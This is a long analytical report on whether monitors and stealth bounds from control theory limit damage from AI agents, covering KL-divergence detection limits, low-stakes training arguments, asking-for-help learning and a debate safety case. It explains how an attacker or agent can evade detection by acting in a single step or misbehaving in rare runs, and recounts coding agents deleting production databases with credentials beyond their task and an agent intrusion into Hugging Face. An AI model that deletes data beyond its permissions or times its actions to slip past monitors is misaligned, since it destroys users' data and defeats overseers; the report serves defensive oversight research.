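# Limits on stealthy damage when a single AI agent action can be catastrophic

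## Background: monitored agents, stealthy attackers and two kinds of harm

Control engineers design systems that automatically regulate factories, power grids and waterworks. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recounts about two decades of their research on how vulnerable these systems are to attack. This research often produces an upper bound on the damage an attacker can cause while staying below a given level of detectability. It would be very useful if a monitor similarly limited the unnoticed damage from AI systems that act on their own. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the damage comes about.

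### A reactor and a database

*A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024) simulates a stirred-tank chemical reactor whose controller regulates the reaction temperature partly through the temperature of the cooling medium. An attacker who can falsify the commands to the cooling system can push the reaction away from its set point, the intended temperature. *EPASAD* (2022) describes similar simulated attacks on a larger chemical plant, where tampering with the agitator or the cooling-water valve makes the reactor heat up.

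Such attacks usually take time, because each false signal moves the process only a little. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) fed false pressure readings to a simulated reactor, and the real pressure took about 20 hours to pass the safe limit of 3,000 kilopascals. They say such a delay may give operators time to notice and step in. But in the example that opens *Grounds for Suspicion*, by Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), a slowly growing error in the level readings made a reactor overflow 34 hours after the attack began, and the detector raised no alarm before the liquid crossed the safety limit.

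Suppose a software company lets a coding agent work on its servers. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text; Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* gives running code and sending messages as examples of such actions. This agent takes 10,000 actions a day, nearly all of them routine, such as opening files, editing code and running tests. But one action is a command that deletes the customer database. That single command destroys the data within seconds, so the harm does not build up gradually. The same thing happened to the software firm PocketOS in April 2026, according to its founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

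The reactor suffers gradual harm, which adds up over many actions that each do little, while the company suffers one-step harm, which a single action completes. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) draw nearly the same distinction between their own field and ordinary computer security in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They write that attacks on information systems mostly have binary outcomes, whereas an attacker can adjust the damage to a plant along a continuous scale. But an agent could also do gradual harm to a computer system, for example by weakening a code base one small flaw at a time.

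### False alarms and misses

A monitor is anything that observes an agent's actions, or a plant's signals, and can raise an alarm or stop the activity. For the reactor, it is typically a program that uses a model of the plant to predict the next sensor reading and raises an alarm when the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold. For the coding agent, it might be a second AI model that scores each command, or a person who reads the log.

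Either monitor needs a model of nominal behaviour, the probability distribution of its observations when nothing is wrong. It has to be a distribution because sensors are noisy and an agent that is working properly still does odd things occasionally. Urbina and colleagues stress that plant engineers have a great advantage here, because water levels and voltages must obey physical laws and a good model can therefore predict them closely. No physical law determines how often a well-behaved coding agent changes file permissions, so its operator has to estimate nominal behaviour from past logs. Errors in that estimate carry over to any bound based on it.

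A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a failure to raise one when something is. Eliminating either one alone is easy. A detector that always reports an attack never misses, as *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) notes, but its false-alarm probability is 1. Reducing both is hard because proper and hostile behaviour can produce the same observations, and the monitor will sometimes be wrong however it classifies them.

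A designer can at best cap the false-alarm rate and then minimise missed attacks. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, give the standard result that the likelihood-ratio test achieves this minimum. The test computes how many times more likely an observation is under attack than under nominal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold. To run it exactly, the defender must know the distribution of observations under attack, which defenders rarely do. The test's error rates are therefore better treated as a limit on how well any monitor can perform than as a forecast for a particular one.

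Suppose a filter marks each of the coding agent's commands as suspicious or unremarkable, that 1% look suspicious under nominal behaviour and 2% do under attack, and that commands are independent of one another. After 100 commands, the monitor must decide from the number of suspicious commands, which averages one under nominal behaviour and two under attack. If it raises an alarm at three or more, it raises a false alarm on about 8% of nominal batches and misses about 68% of attacks. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. With a threshold of four, false alarms fall to about 2% and misses rise to 86%.

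More observations reduce both error rates. Over a whole day, the counts average 100 and 200, and an alarm set at 150 keeps both rates well below one in a thousand.

In practice, the threshold tends to depend on how many false alarms the staff will tolerate. For the detector in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017), the designer picks a false-alarm rate and sets the threshold so that nominal behaviour exceeds it exactly that often. Urbina and colleagues prefer to state the expected time between false alarms, because the workload is harder to see from a percentage. For example, if the company's monitor judged all 10,000 of the day's commands separately, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 100 false alarms a day.

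### Measuring the evidence in nats

How many observations a monitor needs depends on how far behaviour under attack differs from nominal behaviour. The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P for the distribution of what the monitor sees under attack and Q for nominal behaviour. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every observation x that the monitor could make (for continuous readings an integral replaces the sum). The logarithm is the weight of evidence that one observation gives for attack over no attack, and the formula averages this weight over the observations that an attack produces. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.

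The filter has only two outcomes, suspicious and unremarkable, so the sum has two terms:

D = 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0139 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.0039 nats per action.

The first term is the evidence from commands that look suspicious. The second is negative because an unremarkable command is slightly more typical of nominal behaviour, so it slightly reduces the total evidence. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and the same filter gives 0.0031 when P and Q are swapped, so anyone who quotes a KL figure should state which distribution comes first.

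Evidence from independent actions adds up, so a day of 10,000 actions carries about 39 nats. The Chernoff–Stein lemma, from which Bai and colleagues take their definition of stealth, connects this total with error rates. If the defender holds the miss rate fixed, the false-alarm probability of the best test shrinks roughly like e^(−kD) after k actions. That factor is around 10^(−17) for k = 10,000, 0.68 for k = 100 and 0.996 for k = 1, so a single action gives this monitor almost no evidence. The lemma describes long runs, so the figures for small k are only illustrative, but the exact counts above support the same conclusion.

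### What staying hidden costs an attacker

A stealthy attacker limits what he does in order to avoid detection. Definitions of stealth differ, so the meaning of a claim about undetected damage depends on which one is used. Anand and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it never pushes the detector past its threshold. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* also covers attacks that set off alarms exactly as often as false alarms occur without an attack. Both definitions refer to one particular detector, and an attack that is stealthy against it may be obvious to a better one.

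Bai and colleagues define stealth against every possible detector. An attacker is ε-stealthy if no detector with a miss rate below a fixed level can make its false-alarm probability decay exponentially at a rate faster than ε. They prove that such an attacker must keep the long-run average KL divergence at or below ε nats per time step. A stealth limit is an upper bound on this divergence, or on detectability more generally.

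One detector that Cárdenas and colleagues study shows how a stealth limit curbs gradual harm. It keeps a running total of the gaps between expected and received readings, subtracts a small allowance b at each step for ordinary noise, and sounds an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ. An attacker who shifts the reading by a constant amount c for n steps builds up a total of n(c − b). To stay unnoticed for all n steps, the attacker must keep c at or below τ/n + b. A longer attack therefore requires smaller shifts, and over a very long attack the largest permitted shift falls towards b.

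This slows the harm but doesn't necessarily stop it. Urbina and colleagues measured the effect on a working water-treatment testbed, where water with a pH below 5 damages membranes and pipes. When the monitor used their most accurate model of the process, an undetected attacker would have needed more than five minutes to reach that level. With two cruder models, the attacker would have needed less than three. None of the models kept the pH above 5 indefinitely, but the better one gave more time, which is valuable when an operator can use it. Bai and colleagues prove a more general result, an upper limit on the attacker's average damage that rises with ε.

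Setting n = 1 in the formula for c gives a permitted shift of τ + b, so the attacker can use the entire allowance in one step. This is seldom alarming at the reactor, because a single false reading acts on a large vessel for only one sampling interval and the correct readings that follow begin to undo its effect. Much of the protection comes from the slowness of the plant. A bound derived for the plant assumes that slowness, but a database has no comparable inertia.

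### One hundred actions in ten thousand

Suppose that 100 of the coding agent's 10,000 daily actions could destroy or disclose something for good. They might delete a production database, overwrite the only backup, or send customer records or an AI model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work) to an outside address. These actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects with the means and time available.

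The proportion is realistic, as far as anyone has measured it. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. But that figure covers one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, Claude itself classified the calls, and the study's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which normally does no harm. A particular deployment may have many more than 100 dangerous actions a day, or none.

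The 100 dangerous actions are also different from the 100 or so that the filter marks as suspicious on an ordinary day, although both groups happen to be 1% of the total. The filter can mark a harmless command because it looks strange and miss a deletion that ruins the company because it looks like routine cleanup.

An attacker at the reactor has a reason to stay hidden, because an alarm lets the operator switch to a safer mode of operation and cut the attack short. But an AI agent that can complete its attack with one command loses little if the alarm sounds a second later, and an agent that deletes a database by mistake was never trying to hide. The stealth limit may not apply to either agent.

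The other feature is the damage measure, the quantity that a bound limits. Bai and colleagues use an estimation error averaged over the long run. Many of the measures that Anand and colleagues review also total the error over a period, though some instead capture whether the attacker can reach a dangerous state at all. In an average over 10,000 actions, each action has a weight of one ten-thousandth. That seems about right for one wrong cooling command, but in a high-stakes setting, where a single decision can be catastrophic, the same weighting could make the loss of the database look negligible. It is therefore unclear what a defender can conclude from a bound on accumulated damage when one action is enough to cause a catastrophe.

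## Deciding whether a deployment is low-stakes or high-stakes

A bound on accumulated damage is most useful when no single action can do much damage. A defender who wants to rely on such a bound first has to find out whether this is true of the deployment. That often depends on ordinary details, such as which credentials the agent can access and where the backups are.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

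In 2021, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one where a handful of decisions can do only a little damage. People then need to care only about how the system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Retraining has to change the behaviour before something irreversible happens, so the definition excludes any AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources.

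The formal version uses two quantities. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system produces output y at step t and behaves as intended at every later step. Then ρ is an upper limit on how much a single output can matter:

U_t(y) − U_t(y′) ≤ ρ for all outputs y and y′.

The other quantity, k, is the latency, the number of steps before developers can retrain the system on what happened at step t. Christiano wants the system's total utility over T steps to fall short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρk√T), where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues adopt this definition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) and call a setting low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake.

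Suppose the coding agent's worst possible action is a bad edit that costs $1 to repair (ρ = $1), and retraining takes effect 10 actions later (k = 10). With the constant set to 1, the formula allows a shortfall of 1 × 10 × √10,000 = $1,000 over a day's 10,000 actions, compared with $10,000 if every action went wrong. Over a year it allows about $19,000 out of a possible $3.65 million. But if the agent can also delete a database worth $5 million, ρ rises to $5 million. Faster retraining reduces only k, so even retraining after every action leaves ρk at $5 million.

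The formula is also very sensitive to delay. If the company retrains the agent once a night, k is 10,000. The permitted shortfall then exceeds the damage from getting every action wrong until the agent has taken k² = 100 million actions, which takes about 27 years. The formula is only an upper limit, so the real damage may be much smaller. Still, an operator who calls a deployment low-stakes because someone will correct the model later should check how long the delay will be.

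Christiano isolated the low-stakes setting because it separates the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making sure that the trained system reliably pursues that objective in new situations. When stakes are low, the second problem mostly goes away. Developers can train on the decisions that come up, and although the system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, it does little damage over the whole period of adjustment. He also found the low-stakes problem easier to state precisely than the problem of avoiding catastrophes. He acknowledges a gap in his argument. The √T guarantee can be proved for convex loss functions, but neural networks don't have convex losses, and he offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

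A system can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. He thinks AI could still cause a huge amount of trouble there if people can't understand what it is doing, because things can get worse gradually without anyone recognising any of the steps as bad. Retraining corrects this kind of harm only if whoever scores the decisions can tell good ones from bad ones.

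Research on overseeing AI systems that may be untrustworthy, such as the work of Buhl and colleagues, divides deployments in the same way.

### A hundred errors in ten thousand rounds

Christiano's √T comes from online learning, which studies systems that have to perform well while they are still learning. Performance is usually measured by regret, the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best policy it could have followed. Typical guarantees limit regret to roughly √T over T rounds, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025). If every error costs one unit and the best policy makes none, a learner with this guarantee may make about 100 errors in 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 in a million. The number of errors keeps growing even though the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

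Most companies could tolerate a guarantee of at most 100 errors in 10,000 edits if the errors were merely clumsy. But the guarantee is worthless when one error can be fatal, because a learner can delete the customer database in round 37 and still satisfy it by making no more than 99 other errors.

Most algorithms from learning theory in effect try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which is unsafe for a surgical robot because some of its mistakes can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. They drop this assumption and define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error as well as a disaster for society.

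### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the payoff μ_t is the probability that step t passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

which by the chain rule of probability is its chance of getting through all T steps. Each factor is conditional on the past, so the steps need not be independent.

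The product of the actions' payoffs can be low even when their average is high. If each of the coding agent's 10,000 daily actions has a payoff of 0.9999, the average is 0.9999, but the product is about 0.37, so the company faces a 63% chance of catastrophe that day. If instead 9,999 actions are perfectly safe and one has a payoff of zero, the average is still 0.9999, but the product is zero. To keep the day's risk below 1%, the typical action would need a catastrophe probability of about one in a million.

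The agent can ask a mentor for help. The mentor is a supervisor who, when asked, shows what he or she would do in the current situation. Regret is now the difference between two chances of avoiding catastrophe:

R_T = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

Ordinary online learning requires only that the average regret per step approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Plaut and colleagues require the expected total regret to approach zero. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent needs its mentor less and less often. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

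The total risk can fall as the number of steps, T, rises because the designer knows T in advance and tunes the algorithm to it. An agent built for a longer run is therefore more careful from the start.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Without further assumptions, asking for help is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

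The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and splits this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about any other. An agent that rarely asks for help will never ask about most sections, so it has to guess in those and is wrong about half the time.

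In a run with 10,000 steps, 1,000 sections and 100 questions, for example, the agent guesses on about 9,000 steps and gets about 4,500 of them wrong. In the proof's construction, with the parameter that controls the size of the risks set to 1, a wrong guess has on average a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of finishing the run without one is about a third. With 100 million steps, a million sections and 10,000 questions, that chance falls to about four in a million, because the agent makes about 11,000 times as many wrong guesses and each is only a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

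Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding two assumptions. They assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an algorithm could learn in ordinary online learning, where catastrophe is impossible. They also assume what they call local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's action for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

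|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is some fixed number.

The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a rule for when to ask the mentor. Hedge keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those whose actions differ from the mentor's. The rule makes the agent ask whenever Hedge selects an action that the mentor has not already demonstrated in a similar situation. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the rule limits the harm from each one, because under local generalisation a mistake in a familiar situation can't be very dangerous. As T grows, the total regret and the rate of questions both approach zero.

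The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the system. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent can't tell them apart without trying one. Some earlier definitions of regret measure performance only from the state the agent has already reached. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell has no regret, because nothing it does there changes its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started in the same state and went to Heaven, which gives a regret of T − 1.

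They prove that an agent with a mentor can keep this kind of regret growing more slowly than T, while the rate at which it asks questions again approaches zero. This bound is useful even when errors are irreversible, because choosing Hell at the start adds nearly T to the regret. Regret can therefore grow more slowly than T only if the probability of that choice shrinks towards zero.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The number of questions it asks grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of actions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If n is 10 and the constants are ignored, it asks about 6,600 questions in 10,000 actions. A coding agent's situation probably has many more than 10 dimensions. The algorithm also needs a perfect way to tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, which nobody has.

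For agents that use tools, local generalisation is probably the most worrying assumption. A command that deletes a test database may differ by a single identifier from one that deletes the live production database. If the agent's measure of distance puts the two commands close together, the assumption fails and the agent may not ask the mentor when it most needs to. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalisation the guarantee can fail even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

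### A safety case that needs low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular deployment. Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The safety case makes four claims:

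1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. At that level of play, the system makes errors in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The fourth claim is the low-stakes assumption. Buhl and colleagues call the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome Z, and argue that the agent won't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, so the agent takes 10 bad actions on average. If Z is 50 and bad actions are independent, an unacceptable outcome is practically impossible. If bad actions can cluster, up to one run in five could contain 50 or more, even though the average is still 10. If Z is 1, independent bad actions lead to an unacceptable outcome in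 more than 99.99% of runs.

They treat every error as if a competent adversary had chosen it, because nobody can tell in advance where the judging will fail. The low-stakes claim therefore depends heavily on the environment. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends out a research paper that goes through repeated checks. Developers reset the datacentre between runs so that bad actions can't accumulate.

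In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because training corrects an error only after it has happened, which is too late. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and they say that even the low-stakes argument is not strong with current techniques. One of their ideas is to apply similar training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They think this might repair the third claim but not fully repair the fourth.

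*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life. The criticism also applies to the claim that a deployment is low-stakes, because a new credential or tool can suddenly make it high-stakes. The agent can also change, and Buhl and colleagues note that continued training might enable it to do the same harm in fewer steps.

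### Three questions about a deployment

Christiano's definition suggests three questions to ask about any deployment: how much damage can the worst single action do, can anyone undo it, and how much time is there to respond?

To estimate how much damage a single action could do, the defender should consider every action the agent's credentials permit, including those nobody expects it to take. Buhl and colleagues' pessimism about errors is sensible here, because an average over likely mistakes will usually leave out the catastrophic one. The defender can then compare the estimated damage with what the owner could bear to lose.

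When judging whether anyone can undo an action, the defender shouldn't count a backup that the same command can delete, and a backup that nobody has ever restored from is weak evidence that the action can be undone. Disclosure is harder to undo than deletion, because a backup can't retrieve customer records that were sent to an outside address.

Response time is easier to judge as a number of actions. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes about seven a minute, so an operator who needs ten minutes to answer an alarm should expect about 70 more actions in that time. The deployment is low-stakes only if the owner could bear the worst damage that 70 consecutive actions could do.

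A deployment is high-stakes if even one available action is very damaging, practically irreversible and too fast for anyone to stop. The same action must meet all three conditions. Nobody can recall an email to a customer, but it seldom does much damage. A command that takes a website offline may do a lot of damage, but the operator can often reverse it within a minute. The accident at the reactor that overflowed after 34 hours was damaging and hard to undo, but a better detector would have had plenty of time to help. When it's unclear whether an action meets the conditions, it seems wise to assume high stakes, because wrongly assuming low stakes can lead to much more damage.

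### PocketOS and later deletions

The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 shows how easily an owner could have got these answers wrong beforehand. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, says that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with its credentials during a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to the account quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. One call deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

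Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane told customers and readers that three months of reservations were gone. People arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies could not find their bookings. Yet Crane had created the token only to manage web domains, and says he had no idea it could delete production data. If he had estimated the worst possible damage from the token's purpose, his estimate would have been close to zero.

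It is harder to say whether the deletion was irreversible, but the reports of a recovery are probably right. Crane said that more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of recent months. But Τα Νέα's *Αδιανόητο* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive restored all the data within an hour on the evening of 26 April, from internal emergency backups that customers could not use. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also records that Railway helped to recover data, and according to Financial Express, Crane later confirmed the recovery.

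Even so, PocketOS could not have planned on backups that it didn't know about, so a defender who assessed the deployment the day before should have concluded that nobody could undo such a deletion. Recovering the data also didn't undo the disruption to the rental companies that weekend.

The answer also depended on how someone deleted the volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions through the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. Railway has since extended this window to the programming interface, according to a company blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

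These statements by Railway support Crane's claim that the call took effect immediately and could not be undone. The nine-second figure and the sequence of events inside the company come mainly from his account. If the figure is right, a person would not have had time to read an alert, understand it and revoke a token. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote a "confession", but a model's description of its earlier reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action.

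*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar case in July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and backups saved only part of the data. At PocketOS too, the agent apparently assumed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment. Such mistakes are a practical reason to doubt local generalisation, because a dangerous command can look almost exactly like a harmless one.

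TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another deletion, by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and marks the claim as an allegation. If the figures are right and the pace was steady, stopping the process after ten seconds would have limited the loss to about 4,700 files. So a fast response can sometimes limit the damage after a destructive operation has begun, although few people would react that quickly. By contrast, the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, so there were days rather than seconds to respond.

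## Reading a control-theory bound on stealthy damage

A company that finds its agent is permitted to take a high-stakes action may still have a monitor, perhaps with a mathematical guarantee. The theorem of Bai and colleagues is a good model for such guarantees because its definition of stealth doesn't depend on any particular detector and its bound is exact for many plants. The bound limits an average, and how reassuring that is depends on the plant.

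### The plant and its filter

Bai and colleagues describe the plant with two equations:

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k

y_k = C x_k + v_k

Here x_k is the state of the plant at step k, for example the temperatures and pressures inside a reactor. The controller sends the command u_k, and the sensors return the reading y_k. The fixed matrix A determines how the state develops by itself, B how commands change it, and C how the readings depend on it. The random term w_k is the disturbance to the plant, and v_k is the sensor noise. Both are Gaussian and independent from one step to the next.

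The controller can't measure the state directly, so it estimates it with a Kalman filter, a standard procedure that predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction after each reading. The innovation is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. Under nominal behaviour, the innovations are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance at every step. They contain all the evidence in the readings, so a detector loses nothing by using only them.

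For example, suppose a reactor has one temperature sensor, and any deviation from the set point shrinks by 10% per step (A = 0.9, B = C = 1). If the disturbances have a variance of about 0.3 and the sensor noise has a variance of 0.5, the filter's prediction error has a variance of 0.5. The innovations then have a variance of 1, so about 95% of readings fall within 2 °C of the prediction. Each new reading corrects the filter, so any error in its prediction shrinks to 45% of its size at every step.

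The attacker replaces the controller's commands with its own. Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model, the noise statistics and the controller's original command, but not the noise itself. The filter still uses the original commands to estimate the plant's state, so its estimates become less accurate. The attacker does not alter the sensor readings.

### Stealth as a rate

In symbols, an attack is ε-stealthy if, for every detector with a capped miss rate, the false-alarm exponent

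−(1/k) × ln p_k

is at most ε in the long run, where p_k is the probability of a false alarm after k readings. In other words, p_k shrinks no faster than roughly e^(−kε).

If the attack is ergodic, this amounts to a limit of ε on the average KL divergence per step, by the Chernoff–Stein lemma. Ergodic roughly means that all of the attack's typical behaviour appears in a single long run.

Bai and colleagues also claim that every ε-stealthy attack, ergodic or not, has an average divergence of at most ε. Their proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, and the claim can fail. Suppose an attacker tosses a fair coin once, before the first step. On heads the attacker does nothing, and on tails the attacker disturbs the plant enough that every reading provides 10 nats of evidence of the attack. A detector that raises an alarm in at least 90% of runs with this attacker must raise one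 in at least 80% of the heads runs. Those runs look exactly like nominal behaviour, so the detector's false-alarm probability is at least 80%. The attack is therefore ε-stealthy for every positive ε, although its average divergence is about 5 nats per step.

An AI agent that behaves well in most runs and terribly in a few is structured much like this attacker. The safe reading of the theorem is that its limit on KL divergence is a separate assumption, which a defender can't deduce from the agent being hard to detect.

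Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, point out that even when an attack satisfies the definition, the total divergence can grow in proportion to time, so a detector may eventually catch it. The parameter ε is therefore better understood as the rate at which the attack becomes detectable. Khazraei and colleagues prefer a stronger condition, which limits detectability over the whole record.

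### The theorem and its numbers

The damage measure is the error in the filter's predicted reading. Bai and colleagues square this error, divide it by the normal variance of the innovations so that they can add up sensors with different units, and average the result over an unlimited number of steps. If the average KL divergence per step is at most ε, then

average weighted error ≤ normal value + N × (δ(ε/N) − 1),

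where N is the number of outputs, meaning separate sensor readings. The function δ is defined by the equation

δ(x) = 2x + 1 + ln δ(x).

Since δ appears on both sides of the equation, one has to solve it numerically and take the solution that is at least 1. The reactor has one output and a normal weighted error of 0.5. The table gives the bound as a root-mean-square error in degrees and also lists the rough false-alarm factor after 100 readings, e^(−100ε).

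| ε (nats per step) | δ(ε) | Largest average prediction error | False-alarm factor after 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 °C | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.84 °C | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 1.13 °C | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 2.00 °C | 4 × 10^(−44) |

An attacker with ε = 0 can do no damage by this measure. At 1 nat per step, the attacker can nearly triple the average error, but a good detector would find the attack almost immediately. For small ε, the extra error δ(ε) − 1 is close to 2√ε, so making the monitor 100 times stricter reduces the permitted damage only about tenfold. For large ε, the bound grows by about 2 for every additional nat.

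More outputs also help the attacker, who can spread the same divergence over all of them. With ten outputs and ε = 1, the extra weighted error can reach 10 × (1.77 − 1) = 7.7, compared with 3.5 for a single output.

The bound applies to the error in the controller's prediction of the plant's state, not to the reactor's temperature. If the reactor is 50 °C too hot and the controller predicts that temperature exactly, the prediction error is zero.

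### Why the bound holds

The proof is easiest to follow with one output. Suppose an attack multiplies the mean square of the innovations by a factor s. Among all distributions with a given mean square, the normal distribution with mean zero has the highest entropy, which makes it the hardest to tell apart from nominal behaviour. Its divergence from nominal is ½(s − 1 − ln s) nats per step, so any attack that inflates the mean square by s must have at least that divergence. Setting this minimum equal to ε and solving for s gives the equation for δ. δ(ε) is therefore the largest inflation an attack can achieve with a divergence of at most ε nats per step.

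Patterns over time only make an attack easier to detect. Bai and colleagues split the divergence per step into a term for how far each innovation's distribution is from the nominal one and a term for how well earlier innovations predict the next. Nominal innovations are independent, so any such predictability is additional evidence of an attack.

The last step connects the innovations to the damage. An innovation is the sum of the filter's prediction error and the sensor noise, which are independent, so the mean square of the prediction error equals the mean square of the innovation minus the noise variance. Because the attacker can't change the noise, all the damage shows up in the innovations, where a detector can observe it, and limiting either the innovations or the damage also limits the other.

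For plants that are right-invertible, some attack reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions. Right-invertibility roughly means that the commands can steer every output independently, which requires at least as many commands as outputs. To reach the bound, the attacker needs to know only the intended command, and seeing the plant's true state gives no further advantage. For other plants the bound still holds but may be loose. In an example with two commands and three outputs, Bai and colleagues found a modest gap between the bound and the best attack they constructed.

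The divergence ½(s − 1 − ln s) rises more steeply as s grows, so the attacker does the most average damage for a given total divergence by spreading it evenly over time. An agent that needs only one command to cause its worst damage has no reason to spread the divergence out.

### An attack that stops

Bai and colleagues don't discuss attacks that end after a finite number of steps. The conclusions below about such attacks are this report's derivation from their definitions.

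Let K be the total KL divergence of an attack, counting any traces that it leaves in later readings, and suppose K is finite. A detector turns all the readings into a single answer, alarm or no alarm. Processing data can't create evidence, so the divergence of this answer can't exceed K. If the detector raises an alarm with probability d under attack and f under nominal behaviour, then

K ≥ d × ln(d/f) + (1 − d) × ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)) ≥ d × ln(1/f) − ln 2.

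The second inequality holds because the entropy of a yes-or-no answer is at most ln 2. If the detector must keep its miss rate at or below m, then d is at least 1 − m, and rearranging gives

f ≥ exp(−(K + ln 2)/(1 − m)).

*A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) classifies KL-based bounds of this sort as weak converses, and sharper bounds exist. A weak converse is enough here because it doesn't contain the number of readings k, so the false-alarm probability can't fall below a fixed positive number however long the detector watches. The logarithm of that probability divided by k approaches zero as k grows, so the false-alarm exponent is zero and the attack is ε-stealthy for every positive ε.

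For example, with K = 5 and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the false-alarm probability is at least 0.18%, so the exponent is at most 0.063 after 100 readings and 0.0006 after 10,000.

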